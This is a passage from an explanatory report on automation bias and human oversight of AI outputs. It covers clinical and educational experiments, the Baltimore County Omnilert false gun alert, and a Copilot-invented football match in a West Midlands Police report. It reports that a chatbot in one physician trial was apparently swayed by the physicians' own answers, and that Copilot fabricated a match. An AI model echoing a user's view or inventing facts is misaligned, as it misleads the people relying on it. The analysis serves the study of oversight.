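Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that excessive distrust was more common than excessive trust. The 45% figure is probably too high. The analysis includes 516 trials by cadets, nearly all of the roughly 524 easy trials with AI advice that the design would have produced (236 cadets × 5 easy rounds × 4 of 9 conditions). It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and kept the answer, which should not count as rejecting good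 advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and people with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer. An organisation that asks staff for a written reason only when they override a tool makes it more work to disagree with the tool than to agree. It could instead ask for a short reason for a random sample of both overrides and agreements.

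### AI literacy and overconfidence

Knowing more about AI does not necessarily make people better at judging their own work with it. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 246 people used AI to help solve 20 logic problems from a US law-school admission test. On average, participants overestimated their score by four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, but this correlation doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

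The published version of the research covered two experiments with about 500 people, half of whom used AI. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researchers promised participants extra pay for judging their performance accurately. AI users still overestimated how well they had done.

Clinicians' confidence can also be a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a support tool suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to feel more confident with the tool, though this difference was of borderline statistical significance, and their confidence did not depend on whether the tool was right. A safety team that asks staff how confident they feel after a training course may therefore learn little about whether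 they can catch the AI's errors.

A study of French schoolchildren suggests that practical training can change behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The workshop explained how chatbots work and fail, and the pupils practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Half the prompts the researchers suggested left out important information.

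Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Their final scores were modestly higher. Pupils' own ratings of their AI knowledge and attitudes did not reliably predict how well they did. Being too critical could also hurt pupils' work, as they tended to write worse answers when they replaced a good prompt with their own.

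The study is weaker than a randomised trial because the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. It also measured pupils' behaviour two days after training, not their ability to catch a subtle medical error. But unlike the trial in Pakistan, it had an untrained comparison group.

### Making a judgement before seeing the AI's

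Users who record their own judgement first have something to compare with the AI's advice. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first worked out an answer using ordinary references, then consulted the AI and kept or revised that answer.

| | AI first | Own judgement first |
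|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Average time, leaving out physicians who did not follow the procedure | 631 seconds | 723 seconds |

Overall scores did not differ significantly, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). Among physicians who followed the procedure, those who judged first took about a minute and a half longer per case.

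Both groups did better than physicians working without AI, who scored 75%. The AI alone scored 87%, so physicians stood to lose more by ignoring its advice than by following it. The trial suggests that judging first may lower scores when the tool is good. Because the researchers planted no errors, it could not test the main reason for judging first, which is to catch wrong outputs.

The design also had a weakness that a hospital could easily repeat. Physicians pasted their own answers into the chatbot along with the case. The chatbot was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, but the transcripts suggested that the physician's answer influenced its analysis, so agreement between the two could be falsely reassuring. A team that wants an independent second opinion should give the tool only the case and compare the answers afterwards.

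### Warnings and traffic lights

A short warning can reduce the influence of wrong advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 university students to diagnose an invented disease by deciding whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. An AI gave them wrong advice on all 10 samples with 40% dark cells and right advice on the other 50, an error rate of 16.7%. The researchers told one group nothing about the AI's accuracy and gave the other two groups the same rounded figure in different words.

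| What students learned about the AI | Errors on samples with wrong advice | Errors on similar samples after the AI was off | Students' later estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% | 22% |
| "80% of recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| "20% of recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% | 27% |

The warning about errors did not make students worse at the samples on which the AI was right. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing errors over accuracy, but students told about the AI's errors did not differ significantly from those told about its accuracy. The only clear difference was in the second half of the AI-assisted samples, between students told of the 20% error rate and those told nothing.

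Uninformed students also seem to have kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers switched the AI off. They misclassified 19% of the samples with 40% dark cells, but only 3% of those with 60%, which should have been equally easy. Turning off a faulty tool may therefore not immediately restore people's earlier judgement.

In the second experiment, with 198 adults, a general warning that AI can be biased and wrong reduced errors on the affected samples from about 30% to 17%. A third experiment added a group without AI. Participants who received both AI advice and the warning still made more errors than those who worked alone.

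More specific warnings can help doctors, too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the Lahore team's second trial. The team gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test, and each recommendation came with a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating, averaged from the ratings of three language models of different families.

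Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the warnings helped, but the true benefit could be small. The researchers tested the overall accuracy figure and the individual ratings together, so the trial can't show which one worked.

The ratings may also have worked better than they would in practice. The three models had not made the planted errors themselves, so they had a good chance of recognising them. When a chatbot makes a real mistake, other models may make the same one, just as several AI weather models tend to miss the same events. A hospital should test such a warning on its tool's own past errors before relying on it.

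Other evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments, reports that it has no effect and that several common remedies have a neutral or negative effect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made users less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording.

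### Feedback and practice with known failures

There is less evidence for giving users feedback on a tool's past errors. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed its advice less often afterwards. Early failures can also make people too reluctant to use a good tool. Feedback should therefore also include the tool's successes, in proportion to how often they occur, and cases where a user wrongly rejected its advice.

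Having clinicians practise with deliberately wrong AI outputs is sensible but still needs a proper test. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends it, and also recommends that staff make their own assessment first and pause when the AI's output conflicts with what they see at the bedside. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot. Neither paper includes a randomised comparison to test whether practising on known failures helps staff catch new ones.

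### Artificial errors and real ones

These experiments usually include far more AI errors than a useful tool would make. In both Lahore trials, at least one group saw planted errors in half of the chatbot's recommendations, and 12 of the last 40 mammogram ratings also contained planted errors. These error rates let researchers measure the effect with few participants, but a more accurate tool would probably cause less total harm than the experiments suggest.

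The trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested readers with and without AI software and left the software's own errors in place. The software's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (2.3%). In 12 of those 120, readers adopted the wrong answer in a way that met the study's strict definition of harm, which is 10% of the wrong predictions and 0.2% of all AI-assisted readings. Overall, readers were more accurate with the software than without it.

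A safety team still cannot assume people will catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A nurse who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row has less reason to check the next one.

Written cases differ from real work in other ways. A clinician reading one can't examine the patient again or ask a colleague, whereas call screeners in Allegheny County had the caller's account and the original records. But people in an experiment may look harder for mistakes because they know someone is testing them. Most of these experiments also last no more than an hour or two, so they can't show whether staff learn a tool's weaknesses over several months or gradually stop checking it.

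Real tasks can also produce errors that a written case with a fixed image would hide. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a test in which 20 operators performed live ultrasound scans on the same five patients. AI did not improve their decisions about biopsies (69.8% correct before and 69.2% after). The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, because each operator gave it different images.

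### Knowing where a particular tool fails

General training about AI teaches users that a confident answer can be wrong, but not which answers to doubt. Even knowing the AI's overall error rate may not keep them from following wrong advice. In the experiment with tissue samples, the students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy later gave the closest estimate of its error rate, yet they had followed its wrong advice most often. They needed to know that its errors were all on one kind of sample.

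Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 cases, and 40 of those errors are among the 100 patients with a particular condition. Suppose also that a clinician working alone is right 75% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition.

| What the clinician does | Wrong decisions per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 50 |
| Always follows their own judgement | 250 |
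| Follows their own judgement only for the 100 patients with the condition | 35 |

The tool's overall error rate of 5% is a good reason to follow it. But of the 100 patients with the condition, the tool is right for only 60 and the clinician would be right for 75, so a clinician who knows the tool's typical failures can do better still. A warning that only made the clinician more suspicious of every output could easily do more harm than good.

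Analytical literacy for a safety team should therefore include knowing the tool's error rate on local cases, the kinds of case in which it usually fails, and how to check its output against other evidence. The experiments suggest that this would help. Students and doctors made better decisions when they had information about a tool's errors, and cadets adjusted to information about a tool's testing. But the experiments do not prove it, because none compared training on a tool's local failures with general AI training.

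A large hospital group could run that comparison. It would assign staff at random to one course or the other, then test both groups on new cases in which a realistic share of the AI advice is wrong. It should count the correct advice that staff reject as well as the wrong advice they follow, and repeat the test some months later.

Routine records can reveal some of the same failures. The thyroid review recommends storing the clinician's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision, then looking at changes both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this for 560 assessments in which experts used AI to estimate whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. The experts changed their decision to match the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. The harmful changes were no more frequent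 under time pressure, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger.

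## AI gun detection in Baltimore County schools

In October 2025, officials in Baltimore County, Maryland, correctly dismissed an AI alert about a gun at a high school, but armed police still handcuffed a student there. When someone in an organisation spots an AI error, their judgement has to reach everyone who might act on the output, whereas people in the experiments only had to give a different answer.

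Baltimore County Public Schools has 165 schools and uses Gun Detect, a tool from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches security-camera footage for visible firearms. The tool cannot find a gun in a bag or under a coat. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) described the plan to use it on 7,000 existing cameras as the largest such deployment in the country. The state's inspector general for education later counted 9,500 cameras. The district's three-year, $2.6 million contract ends in 2027.

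An alert is supposed to pass two human checks before anyone calls the police:

1. The software flags an object that looks like a gun and estimates how likely it is to be one.
2. If the estimate passes a threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and either discard it or forward it to the district.
3. Trained staff in the district's central safety office validate or cancel the alert.
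4. If they validate it, they notify the police. If they cancel it, nobody should take further action.

Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says these copies are only "for awareness purposes".

### The evening of 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School, was waiting outside with friends after football practice and eating a bag of Doritos. The district's update gives the times:

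| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the district an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a school-safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

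According to the students' later lawsuit, eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). They found no weapon. The officers had not seen the cancellation, although a colleague in their department had helped decide on it 17 minutes before the first of them arrived.

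Omnilert's staff made the first mistake by forwarding the image. The second check corrected it within two minutes, but the principal didn't know the result. Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. This fairly describes the alert and the review, but leaves out the 11 minutes in which a cancelled alert could still set off a police response.

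It is also unclear how well staff understood the procedure. Two days after the incident, Griffin (2025) reported that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school resource officer. By 28 October, the district had promised steps to ensure staff followed "established protocols", under which only the central safety office calls the police.

WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several officers who looked at the alert image after the search thought it looked more like a bag. By then they knew there was no gun, which makes a bag easier to see. The reviewers who cancelled the alert did not have that knowledge.

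### How the principal missed the cancellation

The inspector general investigated and reported in November 2025, and the Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, summarized the main findings. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. A user zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could miss the text message announcing the cancellation.

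The principal told investigators about trying to contact safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds. If the principal tried to reach safety staff before the report to the resource officer, a phone line that was always answered might have prevented the police response.

Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because nobody produced attendance records. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports that the district loses control over an alert once police are involved. A school official who realises by then that the alert was mistaken may have no quick way to stop the officers.

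### What "fewer than 1%" measures

The district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The students' lawsuit treats this as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews (2026) points out in *What is Omnilalert?* that some of the alerts that didn't require a call involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The software may be right to flag a realistic toy gun, even though nobody needs to call the police about it.

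The inspector general also found that Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. For every 10,000 objects flagged, the numbers would be:

| Stage | Objects |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 10,000 |
| Filtered out by Omnilert's monitoring | 9,600 |
| Forwarded to the district | 400 |
| Serious enough for a call to the police | fewer than 4 |

The 1% figure covers only the alerts left after filtering, so the software's own flags are much less likely to need police than that figure suggests. Even so, the software may rarely make a mistake on any one camera. If the district received 3,000 alerts in two years, each of its 9,500 cameras produced, on average, about four flags a year before filtering and one alert every six years after it. Because guns are so rare in schools, the software can have a low PPV even with very high specificity.

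The lawsuit also claims that the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a firearm. The district could use its past alerts to check how well calibrated such scores are, counting both real and replica guns as correct.

In a pilot of walk-through scanners in Baltimore City's schools, staff found a real weapon after less than 1% of alarms, WMAR-2 News reports. This figure counts weapons found, while the county's counts alerts that required a call to the police, so neither can be used to rank the two systems.

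The county's figure also does not measure how many guns the software misses. Omnilert faces a separate lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, in January 2025. An injured student alleges that the system was running but failed to identify the gunman's handgun before he fired, and that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how lighting, distance and camera placement limit the system. No court has ruled on those claims.

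A district could measure the software's sensitivity by having staff carry replica guns past a random sample of cameras when the buildings are empty and the police have been informed. If the software detected the gun in 45 of 60 passes, its sensitivity under those conditions would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 84%. The test should include the dim corners and distant car parks where the software is most likely to fail.

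### Was it the bag or the hand?

Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. The company declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot judge for themselves.

The inspector general put more weight on Allen's hand. Allen was holding something that extended slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle, near his hip or pocket. According to The Banner, the report says the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". Matthews says the object's reflective properties also played a part, so the two explanations overlap.

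The difference has practical consequences. If glare was the main cause, the school could move a light or adjust a camera. If the hand position was enough, any student holding a phone at hip height might set off an alert, and reviewers should know to expect it. The school could find out with a volunteer, the same camera and the same evening light, changing one thing at a time:

| Staged test | If glare caused the alert | If hand position caused it |
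|---|---|---|
| Same hand position, dull bag | No alert | Alert |
| Same shiny bag, held open at chest height | Alert | No alert |
| Same hand position, same shiny bag | Alert | Alert |

If only the last test produces an alert, the software probably needed both cues. If no test does, the school has not reproduced the original conditions and can't draw a conclusion. The school would need to repeat each test many times, because small movements can change the result. It would also need to ask Omnilert to run the software version and threshold in use that night. Scores would be more informative than alerts alone, because a score can fall a lot without crossing the threshold.

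### Testing the finding of no bias

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether race played a part. The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it does not consider a person's race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. The district had similarly argued that alerts are based on "objects, not individuals".

That reasoning rules out bias from a rule that uses race directly, but not bias from unequal error rates. A dark phone may stand out less against a dark hand than against a pale one, or the training images may have shown some groups holding guns more often than others. Either could produce more false alerts for one group, although there is no evidence that this happens with Omnilert. Race was not an input to Allegheny County's screening tool either, but following its scores alone would have widened the racial gap in investigations.

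The district could measure the error rates instead:

1. Collect every false alert since 2023, including the objects that Omnilert filtered out. They outnumber the forwarded alerts by about 24 to 1, so they would make small differences much easier to detect.
2. Have someone outside the safety office identify the group of each person flagged, from enrolment records where possible.
3. Estimate how often people from each group appear on the cameras, using a random sample of ordinary footage.
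4. Divide false alerts by appearances for each group, and compare the rates.

The third step is easy to leave out. Suppose Black students make up 40% of enrolment and receive half of all false alerts. Their rate of false alerts per enrolled student is 1.5 times that of other students. But if they also account for half of all appearances on camera, perhaps because more of them stay for evening sports, the rate per appearance is the same for both groups. Black students would still face more false alerts per person, and the district would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

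Volunteers with different skin tones could also take part in the staged tests, using the same objects and hand positions. With everything else kept the same, the tests would show whether skin tone changes the software's output.

Davis also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. To investigate that, the district would have to compare how reviewers and principals treated similar alerts about students of different races. Testing the software would not settle the question, and one incident is far too little evidence either way.

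### Retraining, a second false alarm and a lawsuit

The district said it would adopt the inspector general's recommendations, which were to review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and give biannual training to senior staff and police. The district retrained all administrators in November 2025, and police reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. Rogers had earlier rejected calls for a comprehensive evaluation of the system, suggesting that staff already reviewed it regularly.

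On 7 November, 18 days after the Kenwood incident, police went to Parkville High School in the same district after an Omnilert alert. Officers searched the building while students waited in a supervised area, and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*. It is unclear whether safety staff had validated the alert. If they had, the procedure worked as designed, but the reviewers either misjudged the alert or were unsure and chose to be careful. More training on cancellations would not prevent that kind of false alarm.

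On 17 November 2026, the four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (Eberhart, 2026) treats the case as a test of whether a vendor is responsible for false alarms. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, says on its *Omnilert* page that they want damages and an order barring the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

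*Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems too strong, since the district's review did catch the false alert. The complaint's allegation that nobody made sure the cancellation reached the people who acted is more convincing.

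In its *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), the Maryland Center for School Safety found that four of the state's 24 school systems used AI video detection and six more were considering it. Reported training times for weapon detection systems of all kinds ranged from an hour to a day. The center found no definitive research showing that these systems reduce incidents. The study's final report, due by 1 December 2026, was to cover the systems' effectiveness and bias.

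### What an alert procedure needs

One named person on duty should decide whether an alert goes to the police. According to the Maryland study, several people usually receive and follow up on alerts "for redundancy". This protects against a reviewer being asleep or out of range, but when 15 people receive the same alert, any of them can restart a response that someone else has stopped. A district can keep the redundancy by passing an unanswered alert to a named deputy after, say, 30 seconds.

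Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team, which contacts principals when it needs help identifying a student. Its safety director told Griffin that the district had had no false positives, but he also described alerts about toy weapons, so he may have meant that no alert had led to a mistaken police response. Charles County is much smaller than Baltimore County, so its record does not prove that its procedure is better. However, a principal there could not have forwarded an alert, because alerts go only to the security team.

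A cancellation should be as visible as the alert it cancels. A second text message is easy to miss, especially for someone studying the first. The software could instead sound the alert tone again and put "CANCELLED" across the image and video, so that anyone opening the original link would see it. But a screenshot of the alert would not update, and according to the lawsuit, the principal sent one to the resource officer. Every image should therefore carry an alert number, the time and a telephone number for checking whether the alert is still active.

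Anyone who calls the police about an alert should give its number, and the dispatcher should check its status before sending officers or while they are on the way. At Kenwood, reviewers had dismissed the alert in two minutes or less, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. The Lawyers' Committee recommends logging cancellations automatically in the dispatch system and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. Officers who know this can look for the object in the picture before assuming a student is armed.

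These checks must not delay the response to a real gun. Anyone who sees a weapon directly should call the police at once, even if the software missed it or a reviewer cancelled the alert. Someone who has seen only the alert image and disagrees with a cancellation should call the reviewer first, so the reviewer must be reachable at 7 pm as well as during lessons.

A district can run a drill to test how it handles cancelled alerts. It warns the dispatcher, sends an alert marked as a test in the evening, cancels it two minutes later, and records how long each recipient takes to confirm the cancellation. The district telephones anyone who has not confirmed within a minute. If someone reports the cancelled alert to the police, the drill has revealed a fault in the procedure without officers being sent.

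## An AI search error in a police report to a safety advisory group

In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, a written report that mentioned a football match that never took place. The reference came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, a generative AI tool that answers questions in ordinary prose. Nobody caught the error, whereas reviewers in Baltimore County caught a false alert and cancelled it, although the principal missed the cancellation.

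Copilot gave the police no score or threshold, so the error was an invented fact rather than a poor prediction. The false sentence looked just like the true ones around it. Unlike a forecast, such an error can be checked without waiting for an outcome. Football results are public, so anyone could have looked this one up.

### How the group came to advise a ban

A safety advisory group is a local forum where the council, the police, event organisers and others discuss how to keep an event safe. These groups have no basis in statute and take no binding decisions, according to the UK government's reply to MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *4th Special Report* (2026). Councils license sports grounds and enforce safety there. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said in a statement reproduced by Westminster Brief that Birmingham City Council took the decision in this case on the advice of the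 group, which had acted on a police recommendation.

The match was between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, on 6 November 2025. The police had good reasons to consider it high-risk. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), they received reliable intelligence in early September of strong local tension and of calls for people to "arm themselves". At first they still planned for Maccabi supporters to attend. They changed their minds after a video call with Dutch police on 1 October about the violence around Maccabi's November 2024 match against Ajax in Amsterdam, and after reading official Dutch reports on that violence.

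### The false match came after the decision

Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, set out the order of events in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). Cooke's team had watched recordings of the group's meetings and interviewed 20 people. The table also includes the chair's request of 9 October, which is taken from the MPs' report.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
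|---|---|
| 7 October | Police brief the group orally. Cooke found the main briefing accurate in substance, though another officer misstated how many Palestinian flags had burned in Amsterdam |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks the police for a clearer rationale for keeping away fans out |
| 10 October | The senior commander replies with a letter that contains inaccurate statements about Amsterdam |
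| 16 October | Police give a second oral briefing, without those inaccuracies. The group decides that Maccabi fans should get no tickets, and the chair advises Aston Villa accordingly |
| 24 October | The group meets again. A written police report repeats the letter's inaccuracies and adds others, including a match between Maccabi and West Ham United in London |

The police gave the group the report containing the false match eight days after the group had advised a ban. They wrote it because the decision had drawn heavy public criticism, and the chair had asked for the evidence in writing so that the group could reconsider. The false match cannot have persuaded the group to advise the ban, but it may have helped keep the ban in place.

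Many accounts say otherwise. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* puts the AI error "behind" the decision. Jacques (2026), in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, attributes the AI search to the chief constable personally, though Cooke's letter does not. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates possible police misconduct, wrote in August 2026 that the 24 October report "underpinned" the ban. That fits Cooke's dates only if it refers to the decision to keep the ban.

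However, AI may have had some earlier influence. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that several of the police's main claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. It says an AI search supplied some of the information in the 10 October letter, but does not say which statements. One doubtful figure in the letter, that 2,000 Dutch officers were on duty, may not have come from AI, because it also appears in the police's own record of the call with the Dutch.

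Five weeks before the MPs' report, Cooke linked only the West Ham match to AI. But Cooke thought the police commanders would have had the written inaccuracies in mind when they chose what to recommend. AI text may therefore have strengthened the case for a ban before 16 October. Nobody has shown that the group would have decided differently without it. The intelligence about threats in Birmingham was genuine. The MPs also could not rule out political influence, because the group included councillors who had campaigned against the match.

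### Errors that all pointed the same way

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report. These are six of the seven to which Cooke attached no AI cause:

| What the police report said about Amsterdam | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 officers took part in the police response | Dutch commanders said 1,200. They had mentioned 5,000 when talking about a different match, in Paris |
| 500 to 600 Maccabi fans apparently targeted "Muslim communities" on purpose | Some fans targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre, and most Muslim neighbourhoods are outside it |
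| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police said one flag. Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver. People also damaged other taxis and scooters |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, and members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in |
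| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Every error in the table makes the disorder look worse, and most make the Maccabi fans look more dangerous. Unbiased mistakes would sometimes have had the opposite effect. The pattern supports the letter's main conclusion that confirmation bias had influenced the police, but does not prove it, because Cooke gave only a selection of the errors. According to Jacques, the inspectorate defines confirmation bias as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming what one already believes. In police work, that can mean looking for evidence to support a view officers already hold.

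This differs from automation bias because Copilot's false match did not conflict with anything the police believed, and they had no obvious reason to doubt it. They also made similar mistakes with non-AI sources. For example, the official Dutch reports, which the police had read, say that the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter.

### Why nobody caught it

In a large operation, British police put a "gold" commander in charge of the strategy, a "silver" commander in charge of the plan, and "bronze" commanders in charge of parts of the plan, such as intelligence. The silver commander wrote the 24 October report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. Some of the material never passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the bronze commander for intelligence did not help prepare the report. Cooke concluded that the force had therefore not properly validated what it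 told the group.

If the West Ham match had been real, it would have been the best available guide for Birmingham, because the report called it Maccabi's most recent match in the UK. The obvious way for an intelligence officer to find out what happened there was to phone the Metropolitan Police, who would have been on duty, and that call would have exposed the mistake. West Midlands Police had consulted the Dutch police but apparently none of the other forces abroad that had dealt with Maccabi's fans more recently.

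The police may also have missed an earlier clue. According to Computing, the chief constable told MPs that an officer had searched football intelligence systems for previous matches, found nothing, and then looked online. The chief constable was wrong about which online tool the officer had used, but if the rest of the account is right, the empty result should have raised doubts, because a police football database ought to have a record of any European match played in London only two years earlier.

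A sceptical reading was less likely because the group gave its advice before it received the full written evidence. By the time that evidence arrived, the police were defending the recommendation against public criticism. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more later. Other members may have found it hard to object, because the police sent an unusually large and senior delegation to the meetings. Cooke thought the police had argued so strongly that the group had little or no choice.

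The force had also heard mostly from people who opposed the match. It did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community until after it had made its recommendation, so it did not hear beforehand from people who might have questioned its view of the fans. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation.

### The chief constable's mistaken denials

On 1 December 2025, MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, where the West Ham match had come from. Guildford said it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it had come from an AI search. On 6 January, he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. On 12 January, he wrote to say that it had come from Copilot. By then, someone else in the force had told the inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a language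 model invents.

The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks earlier. The MPs criticised his "lack of professional curiosity".

The force took six weeks to give MPs a correct answer about one sentence. If the sentence's author had noted the tool, the question typed into it and the date, Guildford could have found the answer in minutes. The note would have been even more useful before the report went out, because the silver commander would have seen that the only source was a chatbot.

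Poor records also make it hard to explain the errors about Amsterdam. Nobody recorded the video call with the Dutch police. The officer who took part wrote notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. Accounts of the call differ, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

A safety team can avoid this by keeping a list of the factual claims in a report, with the original source of each and the name of the person who checked it. These entries show how three of the claims would have looked:

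| Claim | Source the author would have listed | What a checker would have found there |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | Copilot | No original source, and no such match in published results |
| 5,000 officers took part in Amsterdam | Call with Dutch police | About 2,000 in the force's own record of the call |
| Maccabi fans threw people into the river | Official Dutch reports | One person in a canal, who was a Maccabi supporter |

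The list would have exposed human exaggeration as well as the AI's invention. Checking 40 claims at five minutes each would take three hours and 20 minutes, which is little time for a match that cost an estimated £2 million to police, even without away fans.

### What happened to the force

Mahmood told Parliament in January 2026 that she no longer had confidence in Guildford, who retired soon afterwards. The force apologised and has since barred AI from similar intelligence work.

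In August, the IOPC said it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

A ban on AI might not have prevented the error, because the MPs saw evidence that the use of Copilot was already unauthorised. A ban can also be hard to obey, because AI has entered workplaces unnoticed through search engines and browser plug-ins, as James Arrowsmith, a lawyer quoted by Jacques, points out. An officer may therefore use AI while thinking they are doing an ordinary web search. Police forces elsewhere are likely to use Copilot more. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026)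 announced a national "Copilot Centre of Excellence" for that autumn, to share prompts, good practice and lessons learned.

### Which recommendations would have caught the error

The inspectorate published its full report in September 2026. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) describes three measures on AI:

- Members of safety advisory groups and event organisers should declare where they have used AI tools.
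- They should treat AI-generated material as always needing human verification.
- Chief constables should put robust quality checks around intelligence reports and risk assessments prepared with AI, and the College of Policing should update its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI.

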